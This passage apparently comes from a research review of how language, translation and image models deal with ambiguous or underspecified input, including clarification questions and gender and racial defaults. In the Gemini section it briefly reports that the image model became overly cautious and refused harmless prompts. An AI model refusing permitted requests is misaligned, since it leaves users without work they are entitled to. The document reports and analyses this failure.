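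Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, reported more favourable results. They collected human judgements of almost 1,000 sentences with ambiguous scope and tested versions of GPT-2, GPT-3, Llama 2 and GPT-4. Some models identified people's preferred reading more than 90 per cent of the time. Several were also sensitive to the ambiguity itself, in a pattern similar to people's judgements. Later work, such as *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025), has extended the comparison to language learners.

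These results conflict with the others less than they seem to. Kamath and colleagues treated the reading people prefer as the right answer, so a model that always chose the default reading would score well. The same model would fail AmbiEnt's writing task, which requires every reading, and might do badly on DUST's continuation test, which penalises strong preferences for one reading. The studies also used different sentences and models. On DUST's labelled prompts, Mistral scored 85 per cent for the type that includes scope ambiguity but only 73 per cent for pronouns and missing words. DUST did not test any model as capable as GPT-4.

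### Do newer models notice more?

Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, repeated this DUST test on labelled prompts with small versions of Gemma 3, Mistral 0.3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and found high accuracy. They also checked which words accounted for the difference in perplexity. In "Andrei approached the person with a green chair", the word that creates the ambiguity is "with", which the unambiguous version replaces with "who had". Words like these contributed more than others and sometimes accounted for the entire difference. In many cases other words contributed too, so Prins and colleagues conclude that the models also rely on other cues.

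Larger models can name specific ambiguities when the prompt gives them enough help. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on business tasks that each contained three planted ambiguities. The models received a list of ambiguity types with examples and had to name exactly three. Of the types each model named, 96 per cent were correct for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 88 per cent for GPT-5.1. But the models did not have to decide whether a task contained any ambiguity.

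Models do much worse when they have to decide from the sentence alone whether it is ambiguous. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 on 5,712 Chinese sentences and phrases. Accuracy ranged from 43 to 63 per cent, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 58. Many models gave mostly the same answer whatever the sentence was. Prompting them to reason step by step first made their answers more balanced, but the task remained hard.

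In its written reasoning, one model, Qwen3-32B, missed one reading of a phrase that can mean either "the gardener who tends the garden" or "take care of the garden's gardener". For another phrase, it listed both readings, "all the damaged machinery" and "completely damaged machinery", but judged the first more natural and called the phrase unambiguous. That answer is wrong, but people also usually interpret such phrases by choosing the more natural reading.

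Models may also have information about ambiguity that doesn't show in their answers. *Trick or Neat* (2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states can reliably distinguish ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones. In *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025) found a similar gap with sentences such as "He attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it to London". People tend to take "it" to mean the train formed by the engine and boxcar. Small models from 2024 typically named only the engine, and gave answers allowing the train as a possible meaning only when the prompt suggested it.

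Yet when the researchers cut such sentences off after "sent the", Qwen 2.5 gave the word for the combined object an average probability of 19 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the likelier of its parts. When the verb was "detached", these figures were 5 and 21 per cent. The model had evidently learned what attaching things does, but did not use this when asked about the pronoun. The title of *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) suggests that even a model that recognises an ambiguity may answer as if there were none.

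### Do newer models still commit to one reading?

Mo and colleagues also had models translate each ambiguous Chinese sentence into English 50 times. A translator into English often has to choose one reading, so the translations show which readings a model adopts. The researchers compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions, which have also been trained to follow instructions. One phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The table gives the percentage of translations with each reading, leaving out poor translations and other meanings.

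| Model | Version | The cat protects its owner | Protect the owner's cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Base | 40 | 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction-tuned | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Base | 4 | 86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Instruction-tuned | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Base | 36 | 46 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Instruction-tuned | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Base | 4 | 86 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Instruction-tuned | 0 | 100 |

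Each tuned version chose the same reading every time, but the two smaller models chose one reading and the two larger models chose the other. Even if people default to one reading, that can't justify both choices, so at least some of this certainty is unwarranted.

Over the whole dataset, instruction tuning made translations less varied in meaning and shrank the difference in variety between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. Mo and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models overconfident, but it did not make Qwen 3 14B less sensitive to ambiguity in relative terms. By their measure, the base version's translations were 22 per cent more varied for ambiguous sentences than for unambiguous ones, and the tuned version's were 28 per cent more varied.

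They also criticise models for nearly always translating one Chinese sentence as "It protects the weak", when it can also mean that the weak do the protecting. This is weak evidence of a fault without human judgements, since people would probably favour the same reading. However, models' readings don't always match people's. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) reports that people change their reading of an ambiguous attachment according to what is plausible, and that language models fail to do this.

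Stronger models still have trouble covering every reading. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) includes results for a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, which covered all the valid readings of an ambiguous request in only 16.0 per cent of cases at high reasoning effort and 8.4 per cent at low effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 14.5 per cent. A model that the researchers trained for the task reached 74.1 per cent, so the low scores are not an inherent limit of language models. The task differs from AmbiEnt's, so these scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 32 per cent in 2023.

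No one seems to have published a repeat of DUST's continuation test with newer models. The test also never covered sentences such as "Don't spend too much", which lack information but don't have a few distinct readings. The closest evidence comes from Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026). In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, they trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which invented words each replaced a pair of real ones. "Structalade" replaced "structure" and "marmalade", so it had two unrelated meanings. "Papango" replaced "papaya" and "mango", so it worked like a general word for either fruit.

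In the models' internal states, context determined the meaning of an ambiguous word like "structalade", while words like "papango" kept their general meaning. This matches linguists' distinction between ambiguity and generality. At least in these tiny models, the internal states did not represent a particular fruit when the word didn't specify one.

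## How models use images to interpret underspecified language

Out of context, "They are doing something here" conveys almost nothing. But if two people are looking at the same photograph of a family having a barbecue, the sentence is true, and the listener can see who "they" are, what they are doing and where. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, has some of this context, so it should interpret words such as "they", "this" and "here" better than a text-only model.

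### Two tests of CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a vision-language model that doesn't converse. It converts an image and a text separately into lists of numbers and scores how well the two match. Pezzelle argued that a good model should give similar scores to all true descriptions of an image, however specific they are. In 2023 he tested this with 100 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of images, and the 495 descriptions that came with them. He took the 100 descriptions with the highest CLIP scores and rewrote each in up to six less specific ways. These are the scores for a photograph of a woman with two suitcases:

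| What the rewrite left open | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | The woman is standing above the two packed suitcases. | 0.8565 |
| Quantity | The woman is standing above some packed suitcases. | 0.8275 |
| Gender | The person is standing above the two packed suitcases. | 0.7608 |
| Gender and number | They are standing above the two packed suitcases. | 0.7435 |
| Location | The woman is standing here. | 0.5537 |
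| Object | The woman is standing above this. | 0.4931 |
| Everything | They are doing something here. | 0.4646 |

Across the sample, changing the subject to "they" lowered the score by an average of about 0.16. The fully underspecified sentence scored about 0.40 lower than the originals.

The second test compared "They are doing something here" with ten descriptions picked at random from other images. For 82 of the 100 images, at least one of the ten unrelated descriptions scored higher. For one photograph, six of the ten scored higher, including one about an infant next to a teddy bear.

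The figure of 82 is high partly because CLIP had ten chances to fail on each image. If every unrelated description had the same independent chance p of beating the true sentence, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.82, which makes p about 0.16. Each one would therefore still lose to the true sentence about five times out of six.

### Why CLIP favours detail

Pezzelle suggests that the training data are partly responsible. People who write standard image descriptions write as if for someone who can't see the image, so they include details they would leave out when talking to someone looking at it with them. CLIP's training data, images and texts collected from the web, may be just as unlike conversation.

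The training objective also rewards detail. CLIP learned to score an image higher with its own text than with the texts of other images. The sentence about the suitcases helps to single out its photograph, whereas "They are doing something here" fits almost any photograph of people. If this training worked perfectly, the score would rise and fall with

log [P(text | image) ÷ P(text)]

where P(text | image) is the probability that the text accompanies this image, and P(text) is its probability across all images. Suppose half of all images show people, and "They are doing something here" is equally likely to accompany any of these but never accompanies the rest. The ratio inside the brackets is then 2. For a sentence that suits only one image in 100,000, it is 100,000, and for a false description it is close to 0.

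The objective therefore explains why a vague description scores lower than a specific one, but not why it sometimes scores lower than a false one. Pezzelle also suggests that CLIP may respond to single words, such as "woman", that match something in the picture even when the rest of the sentence doesn't. This fits the second result better, because "They are doing something here" contains no such word.

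### How much the CLIP tests prove

CLIP scores how well a sentence matches an image, so a low score for "The woman is standing here" doesn't mean that CLIP treats the sentence as false. Pezzelle made all the rewrites alone, without strict guidelines, and presents the tests as illustrations. Choosing the 100 highest-scoring originals probably exaggerated the drop, because almost any rewording might have lowered their scores, even an equally specific one. Testing equally detailed paraphrases would have shown the size of this effect, which is unlikely to account for 40 points.

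*Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) provides an independent check using sets of ten nearly identical video frames. People who could see all ten had written a caption for one of them, so that a reader could pick it out. With these captions, a system based on CLIP found the right frame 17.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Its score rose to 27.9 per cent with captions from a program that had seen only the target frame. People did better with the human captions, finding the frame 54.3 per cent of the time on a subset of 1,044 items, compared with 12.8 per cent with the program's.

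This supports the view that CLIP does poorly with language that depends on what else is in view. The human captions were twice as long as the program's, so the result doesn't support the idea that a lack of detail is always the problem. The program also used CLIP's image encoder, which may have made its captions easier for CLIP to match.

### Questions that fit several things in the picture

Newer vision-language models answer questions in words, which shows more directly how they interpret them. Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024), in *RAcQUEt*, studied referential ambiguity, where a phrase fits several things in the picture. They wrote 740 questions, 500 of them about real photographs, such as "What color is the bus?" for a street with three buses. They sorted answers to the questions about real photographs into three classes:

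- Explicit answers ask which bus the user means or describe more than one.
- Implicit answers describe one bus but identify it, as in "The bus in the middle is blue", so the user can notice a misunderstanding.
- High-risk answers, such as "The bus is red", give no sign that there are others.

Four people each answered 25 of the questions, and 91 of their 100 answers were explicit. In half of these, they asked for clarification, and in the other half they described several things. Among the models, GPT-4o had the highest share of explicit answers, at 43.3 per cent, and no model produced a question. Over 79 per cent of the answers from LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat were high-risk, compared with 17.1 per cent for Molmo 7B-D.

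When GPT-4o, LLaVA and Molmo described only one thing, they chose the largest or most central candidate about 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 44 to 52 per cent expected from random choice. This is often a sensible default, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. But Testoni and colleagues avoided questions with one obviously prominent candidate, and the people who answered them rarely assumed that a question referred to one particular candidate. In a separate set of questions, about people described in terms such as "the assertive person", stereotypes often determined which person the models described.

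GPT-4o could often detect the ambiguity. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, 69 per cent of its responses mentioned several candidates somewhere. Yet even with this instruction, no model's final answers were explicit about the ambiguity more than 16.1 per cent of the time.

The human figure of 91 per cent may overstate how often people deal with ambiguity in practice, since the participants were answering isolated questions about unfamiliar photographs. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined dialogues between people working on a task and found only one clarifying question that seemed related to an ambiguous reference. Language models sometimes responded to such ambiguities immediately with a question. People working together can often carry on and correct a mistake once it becomes apparent.

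The smaller models of 2026 still rarely ask users what they mean. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, each with about 8 billion parameters. Some questions came from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025), whose dataset makes clear questions ambiguous by removing or blurring details. Without special instructions, the models almost never asked for clarification. Telling Qwen3-VL to ask when the user's meaning was unclear raised its rate to 44 per cent. Also steering the model, which means changing its internal states in a direction calculated from examples of the desired behaviour, raised the rate to 92 per cent.

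The combination also made the models ask unnecessary questions. Across two datasets, they asked a question or covered several candidates for 86.4 per cent of ambiguous questions, but also for 66.3 per cent of clear ones. Riedler and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from Qwen3-VL's internal states whether a question was ambiguous, and used it to switch the direction of the steering. The rates fell to 73.6 per cent for ambiguous questions and 17.0 per cent for clear ones, and the share of all questions that the models handled appropriately rose from 59.0 to 77.0 per cent.

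Responses that cover several candidates sometimes describe them incorrectly. In a sample of 50 ambiguous questions per model, 26 to 31 responses covered several candidates accurately, while another 9 to 16 covered several but contained factual errors.

### When the picture is not enough

Sometimes the question and the picture are both clear, but the answer depends on a fact that neither contains. A driver might send a photograph of a road and ask, "I am driving on the left lane. Is it allowed?" The answer depends on the country. In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) collected 266 questions that each lacked one such fact, and 266 contrasting questions that a model could answer without asking for clarification.

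When prompted to choose between answering and asking, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL recognised 38 per cent of the questions that lacked a fact needed to answer them, and the smaller InternVL3-2B recognised none. Training on this choice raised the figures to 83 and 24 per cent. But a model also has to ask the right question. In the driving example, a trained system asked whether the road was two-way. Even when the researchers correctly told the Qwen model whether to ask, only 45 per cent of its final answers were right.

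These scores may be too low because GPT-4o played the user and invented plausible replies from the image. A real driver would normally know which country the road is in, but GPT-4o has to guess if the image doesn't show it, so even a perfect question can lead to a wrong answer.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, measured how much omissions matter in 653 questions that people had posted with images on Korean websites. One person showed a ceiling fitting and asked, "How do I remove this?" GPT-5.1 rewrote the questions to include what the users had left unsaid, and three people checked the results. In the rewritten version of this question, "this" became the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hook.

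The rewrites raised GPT-5's score from 48.0 to 57.6 per cent and the smaller GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2 to 43.0 per cent. Letting GPT-5 search the web with the original questions helped less, adding 7.6 points; a search is of limited use when the model has not identified what the question is about.

However, some of the improvement has little to do with the users' intentions, because the rewrites also identify things in the pictures, and GPT-5.1 could check names on the web. For example, a question about "those 3 baby dragons" became one about a particular quest in the game *Genshin Impact*. The model no longer has to recognise the game, which a fellow player would do at a glance. Choi and colleagues had also removed questions that earlier models answered well, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions.

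### Remembering a shared scene

In a longer conversation, a model also has to remember what the two parties have established. *Using Machine Mental Imagery for Representing Common Ground in Situated Dialogue* (Mohapatra, Romary and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 questions about typed conversations from a game. The two players each saw only the room they were in and had to describe their surroundings in order to meet. Some models answered from the full transcript. Another system built a memory during the conversation, made of simple drawings, written summaries or both. The table averages the results for four types of question, with 50 of each.

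| What the model used | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Full transcript, Qwen3-VL-32B | 18 |
| Full transcript, text-only QwQ-32B | 37.5 |
| Written summaries | 39.5 |
| Drawings | 44 |
| Drawings and summaries | 54.5 |

Drawings helped the system distinguish similar things. One player mentioned a bathroom with a red rug and, much later, one with a yellow rug and a red tub. When asked the color of the rug in the room with the red tub, the system answered "red" from its summaries but correctly answered "yellow" from its drawings. Overall, it answered only nine more of the 200 questions correctly with drawings than with summaries, a difference that could easily be chance. With both, it answered 30 more correctly than with summaries alone.

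Both kinds of memory missed some hints. For example, one player asked about the other's room, "It's not yellow?", implying that the first player's own walls were yellow. The system treated the remark as something it couldn't draw and stored nothing.

### Questions from blind users

VizWiz, a phone app released in 2011, let blind people photograph something and record a spoken question about it. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) published 31,173 of these questions, with ten crowdworker answers to each. The most common question was "What is this?" For 28.63 per cent of the questions, crowdworkers responded at least half the time that the question couldn't be answered from the photograph. Some photographs were blurred or dark, and others missed the object.

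*Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) examines why people gave different answers to 29,921 VizWiz questions and 15,034 questions from sighted people. Ambiguity was the most common reason, and applied to 81.3 per cent of the questions. In VizWiz, it often arose when someone asked "What is this?" about a photograph of several objects. People were less confused than the percentage suggests, because ambiguity usually occurred together with differences in wording or detail. In one case, the answers included "store", "shopping area" and "shopping cart". Poor image quality was a reason for disagreement on 23.8 per cent of the VizWiz questions but only 2.6 per cent of the others.

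"This" works between two sighted people because both can see what the speaker is pointing at. A blind user photographing a bottle may not know that a second one is in the frame, and so may not realize that "this" is ambiguous. It is also riskier for a model to assume that "this" means the most central object when the user couldn't check the framing.

VizWiz users asked what type of pills they had, when food expired and what temperature an oven was set to. If a model describes the wrong bottle in a photograph, its answer may be accurate for that bottle and still lead the user to take the wrong medicine. A sighted person could compare the answer with the label, but a blind person may have no independent way to check it. After a less serious mistake, the user loses time and has to take another photograph. Gurari and colleagues did not record what users did with the answers, so their data can't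 show how often mistakes cause harm.

Asking a clarifying question before answering can help, at least in simulation. Cao and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 22.5 per cent of ambiguous VizWiz questions correctly when it chose whether to ask, and 39.5 per cent when a trained version always asked. But GPT-4o, which again simulated the user, had access to the photograph. A blind person may be unable to answer "Which bottle do you mean?" It would be more useful to describe both bottles and where they are, or to ask for another photograph if the labels are unreadable.

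## What translation and image systems assume about people

When it is unclear which bottle a user means, a system can describe both. This doesn't work for outputs that have to be more specific than the input. Finnish uses the pronoun "hän" for both "he" and "she", so a translator into English usually has to pick one. A picture of "a doctor" has to show somebody with a particular face, age and skin colour, although the words don't specify any of these.

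Training data fill many of these gaps. If most of the doctors in the data are men, a system is more likely to produce a man. Developers' instructions can also affect the result, even when users never see them. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied image generators in which a language model interprets the user's prompt following such instructions. When the researchers removed the instructions, the system's internal representations of neutral prompts such as "A botanist" had weaker links to gender. The four generators of this kind also produced more skewed pictures of people than four without a language model, but followed prompts more closely.

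### Pronouns and job titles

The Turkish sentences "Sally ve Adam rakip. O daha hızlı koşuyor" mean that Sally and Adam are rivals and that one of them runs faster. The pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", so the Turkish doesn't specify which one. Google Translate, GPT-4 and two other systems all translated the second sentence as "He runs faster", which makes Adam the faster runner because he is the only man mentioned.

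*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translation into English from six languages without gendered pronouns. In sentences where a stereotype could influence the choice of pronoun, Google Translate used "he" 75 per cent of the time and "she" 19 per cent. A 2023 version of GPT-4 used "he" 60 per cent of the time and "she" 22 per cent. Google Translate used "he" 5.9 times as often as "she" in sentences about leadership, and still 2.8 times as often in sentences about traits traditionally associated with women, so it had a general bias towards "he" that stereotypes strengthened or weakened.

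Translating singular "they" from English raises a different set of problems. To put "They are a nurse" into French, a system has to make three choices:

1. It has to decide whether "they" means one person or several. "A nurse" shows that it is one, so "Ils sont infirmiers", which describes a group, is wrong. According to *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages* (2024), GPT-3 made this mistake when it translated "They are a doctor" into Bengali.
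2. It has to choose a pronoun: "il" (he), "elle" (she) or the newer gender-neutral "iel", which *FairTranslate* (2025) uses for singular "they".
3. It has to choose between "infirmier" and "infirmière", the masculine and feminine words for a nurse. "Iel" does not settle this.

If the speaker said "they" to keep the nurse's gender private, the translation "Elle est infirmière" identifies the nurse as a woman anyway. "Iel" avoids this but isn't an exact equivalent, because French readers may take it as a statement about the person's identity, whereas English speakers routinely say "they" about someone whose gender they don't know.

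Newer systems still favour masculine forms. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, on 1,827 sentences in Basque, which has no grammatical gender. All 15 favoured masculine job titles when translating into Spanish and, where tested, into French. In the Basque Country, 96.5 per cent of housekeepers are women, but the systems used the masculine form in Spanish about 24 times as often as they would have if they had matched that figure. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine. GPT-5's choices followed the labour statistics most closely in Spanish, with a correlation of 0.49.

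A masculine job title in Spanish or French is weaker evidence that a system has assumed the person is a man than "he" is in English, because both languages conventionally use the masculine when a person's gender is unknown. Murillo and colleagues acknowledge this. But the convention doesn't make the choice harmless. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators, cites experiments in which such masculine forms made people think of men even when they were told to read the forms as neutral.

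*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning makes language models less likely to default to a masculine form and better at using context.

### Three remedies in translation

Zahraei and Emami trained a translation model, mBART-50, to use neutral wording. It then translated the Turkish example as "One runs faster" and used a neutral pronoun in 93 per cent of the test sentences where a stereotype could influence the choice. But its general translation quality scores fell in all six languages. The neutral version also loses information. The Turkish speaker means either Sally or Adam, and earlier conversation may have made clear which, but "One runs faster" conveys only that their speeds differ. "They run faster" would be worse, since it suggests that both outrun someone else. Neutral wording works better when the sentence mentions only one person the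 pronoun could refer to.

Offering several translations shows the user what the source left open. *GATE X-E* (2024) has a language model rewrite a translation in masculine, feminine and neutral versions, changing only the genders that the source doesn't specify. For example, in "His uncle talks to himself", translated from Turkish, the word for "uncle" refers to a man, but the nephew or niece could be of any gender, so the feminine version is "Her uncle talks to himself". If a text leaves five people's genders open, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations even without neutral forms, so it would be better for a translation system to let the user change each person's gender separately.

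The system also can't produce the alternatives by translating the same sentence repeatedly. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), the OPUS-MT models gave only masculine words for a mechanic of unknown gender in all four target languages. Versions trained to reduce bias still did so in Spanish, French and Russian.

Asking the user works if they wrote the text and know the people in it, but someone reading a foreign news article probably doesn't know whether the mechanic is a man or a woman. For short texts, showing alternatives is the best of the three remedies, because both kinds of user then learn that the original doesn't specify the gender.

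### What a scene description leaves open

Pictures can also leave things open, but not always the same things as words. The position paper *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) explores this mismatch. It distinguishes ambiguity in the description, details missing from it, and missing information about how the picture should look.

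"A cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard" is ambiguous, because either animal could be on the skateboard. Other descriptions omit what people take for granted. Nobody says that party guests are wearing clothes, and "a monkey cutting a cake" doesn't mention a knife. Some missing details depend on culture. To draw "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet", an image system has to assume what people eat for breakfast and which animals they keep. For "a man counting money in a car", it needs a currency and a side for the steering wheel. The picture also needs a style and a camera angle, and the angle can affect the meaning, as when film-makers shoot from below to make someone look powerful.

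Most of these choices matter little, but choices about people can add up to a stereotype. Hutchinson and colleagues expect the prompt "a boss addressing workers" to produce an image of a male boss, and they discuss two ways of handling such prompts.

Hutchinson and colleagues describe two strategies for turning an underspecified prompt into pictures. In "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture stays as unspecific as the words, so a boss might be a stick figure or face away from the viewer. "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out" instead produces a set of pictures showing different bosses. They consider the varied set more practical in general, because it is hard to draw one picture of an animal on a skateboard that leaves open which animal it is. An application can also combine the two strategies. With any of these approaches, the picture should show whatever the user specified, so a viewer should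 be able to count the buildings in a picture of "eight tall buildings".

A varied set of pictures requires an application that shows several, and developers still have to decide which possibilities the set should cover. Hutchinson and colleagues raise this problem but don't solve it.

### What image generators show by default

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested two commercial image generators, as available in late January 2026, with four prompts that asked only for a photorealistic human being. Each generator made 400 pictures per prompt. The table gives the percentage of pictures that face-analysis software classified as showing women.

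| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5 | 0.8 |
| a person | 99.0 | 36.2 |
| an individual | 89.8 | 8.0 |
| someone | 99.5 | 72.5 |

Neither generator produced a balanced mix of women and men, although women made up 61.5 per cent of the pictures overall. GPT Image 1.5 produced almost no women for "a human being" but a clear majority of women for "someone", although neither expression indicates gender. The classification software also labelled 96 per cent of the people as white, and none of the 1,600 from Gemini as Black or Asian. Such software makes mistakes, but random errors would hardly produce differences this large.

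Prompts that name an occupation often produce pictures of men. *GLEaN* (2026) describes a set of more than 1,000 generated pictures of "a doctor", of which 90.7 per cent showed men. Women make up 43.6 per cent of US physicians, according to figures in *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026). *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney showed a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. In seven of those 11, most US workers are women.

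The skew is often greater than it would be if generators copied the workforce. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 8,000 pictures with four generations of Stable Diffusion, an older family of open models. Women are 48 per cent of US scientists but were 1 to 18 per cent of the scientists in the pictures, depending on the model. Not every generation improved on the last. The share of men was about 77 per cent for the two oldest models, 81 per cent for the next and 70 per cent for the newest.

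When a prompt specifies one attribute of a person, an image generator still fills in the others. Park and colleagues found that the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied attractiveness, which their prompts never mentioned. For each of the 23 generators with enough rated pictures, raters in the United States judged the faces more attractive, on average, than photographs of real people.

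Such faces may affect how people judge others. In a hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues, participants who had seen generated faces chose to interview 72.5 per cent of a set of real candidates, while those who had seen only real faces chose 77.4 per cent. However, the researchers had picked especially attractive generated faces, so ordinary ones may have a smaller effect.

### When Gemini ignored the context

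In February 2024, Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people. Google paused the feature about three weeks later, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Users had complained about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about apparent refusals to show white people, according to Gizmodo (2024).

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and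 refused harmless prompts.

The rule makes sense for football players, because nothing in the prompt or the context indicates their ethnicity. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention skin colour either, so a rule based only on the words treats the two prompts alike. Yet a user who asks for the soldier expects the picture to fit what people know about the German army of the time, which makes the request specific about skin colour even though the sentence is underspecified. Raghavan also gave the example of "a white veterinarian with a dog", which states the skin colour explicitly.

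Experiments with other generators have reproduced the problem. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, asked DALL-E 3 to depict participants in historical events, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States. They scored how often the pictures correctly showed whether each of seven racial groups had taken part. Adding an instruction to show diverse people lowered the score from about 65 to 57 per cent. When a language model first looked up the participants on Wikipedia and added the facts to the prompt, the score rose to about 69 per cent, even with the diversity instruction.

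*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) counts it as an error when an image generator shows groups that don't belong in a picture or leaves out groups that do. It measures the first with precision, the share of the groups shown that belong, and the second with recall, the share of the appropriate groups that are shown. A generator that shows both men and women for "pope" has a recall of 1 for gender but a precision of ½. If it shows only men for "farmer", its precision is 1 but its recall is ½.

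Most of the generators tested had high precision, but many had low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but lost precision because it also varied people whose gender or race was already settled. The best results came from having a language model work out which attributes a prompt leaves open and add suitable ones. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, this method gave higher precision and recall than Firefly or random variation. The test has only 60 prompts, but it suggests that developers don't have to give up variety to avoid mistakes like Gemini's.

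A general instruction to be diverse can fail even without a historical setting. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025), such an instruction changed Grok-2's pictures of chief executives from all men to all women, so they were no more varied in gender. The study was small, with only ten pictures per condition.

### Which default is right?

Even a system that recognises which details the context settles needs a default for the rest. One proposal is to match real-world statistics. The best argument for this is that developers don't have to decide what society should look like, and someone who wants a realistic picture of a workplace gets one. Stable Diffusion would also depict many more scientists as women.

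But it is often unclear which statistics are right. Gupta and Brown's figure of 46 per cent women for "cleaner" combines janitors (about 29 per cent women) with maids and housekeepers (about 89 per cent). US figures may also be wrong for a user in Lagos or Bilbao.

Matching the statistics can also make individual translations less accurate. Suppose a system translates many sentences about real physicians, 43.6 per cent of whom are women, and has no clue to anyone's gender. If it always writes "he", it is wrong 43.6 per cent of the time. If it writes "she" at random in 43.6 per cent of cases, its totals match the statistics, but it is wrong more often:

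2 × 0.436 × 0.564 ≈ 0.49

A system that developers train only to be right as often as possible will therefore turn a small majority into a rule.

The case for varying the output is strongest when the person depicted is invented. A user who asks for "a boss" hasn't excluded anyone, and an invented boss has no true gender for the system to get wrong. Statistics on who works in a profession also reflect past barriers to entering it, and pictures that match those statistics might reinforce the barriers. How far to vary the output is still a matter of judgement. The bias score used by Park and colleagues treats an equal split as ideal, so it would penalise a generator that showed women as 4 per cent of construction workers, their actual share in the United States. People disagree about how biased generators are partly because they use different standards.

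A neutral output adds no claim that the user didn't make. This is a strong argument for neutrality in translation, where a wrong pronoun misstates a real person's gender, but a designer who needs a photograph for a brochure can't use a stick figure. Asking can help because only the user knows whether the person is real and whether realism or variety matters more. But many users don't care, and answering takes time.

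The best default depends on whether the person is real. For real people, a system should use neutral wording or show alternatives, unless the context or the user can supply the missing detail. For invented people, it should offer several varied pictures that fit the context, and follow the statistics if the user wants a representative group. An application that shows only one picture per request can vary its output only between requests, so a user who gets a male doctor can't tell whether the generator shows women half the time or never.

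## Incomplete prompts and conversations with chatbots

A developer who writes a prompt for a travel assistant relies on the model's defaults for everything the prompt omits. Those defaults often suit the developer, but they can change when someone edits the prompt or updates the model. A person chatting with the assistant can supply a missing detail in the next message, but the model may already have answered based on a guess, and that guess can still affect its later answers.

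### Requirements that a prompt omits

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from existing prompts, and GPT-4o proposed others by looking for ways a model could fail. The researchers kept only requirements that at least one of three people thought important. Each test prompt stated only ten of a task's 20 requirements, so the researchers could compare how often models met the same requirement when it was stated and when it was not.

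When a prompt omitted a requirement, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met it 22.6 per cent less often on average. Yet in 41.1 per cent of cases, they met the unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7 per cent, and lowest for requirements that apply only in some situations, at 22.9 per cent. A model can put a summary at the top by default because almost any reader would want one, but to warn a traveller about the weather, it has to recognise that the trip calls for a warning.

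Developers don't seem to know which requirements they can leave out of a prompt. Models met 65.2 per cent of the requirements that came from existing prompts even when those requirements were not stated.

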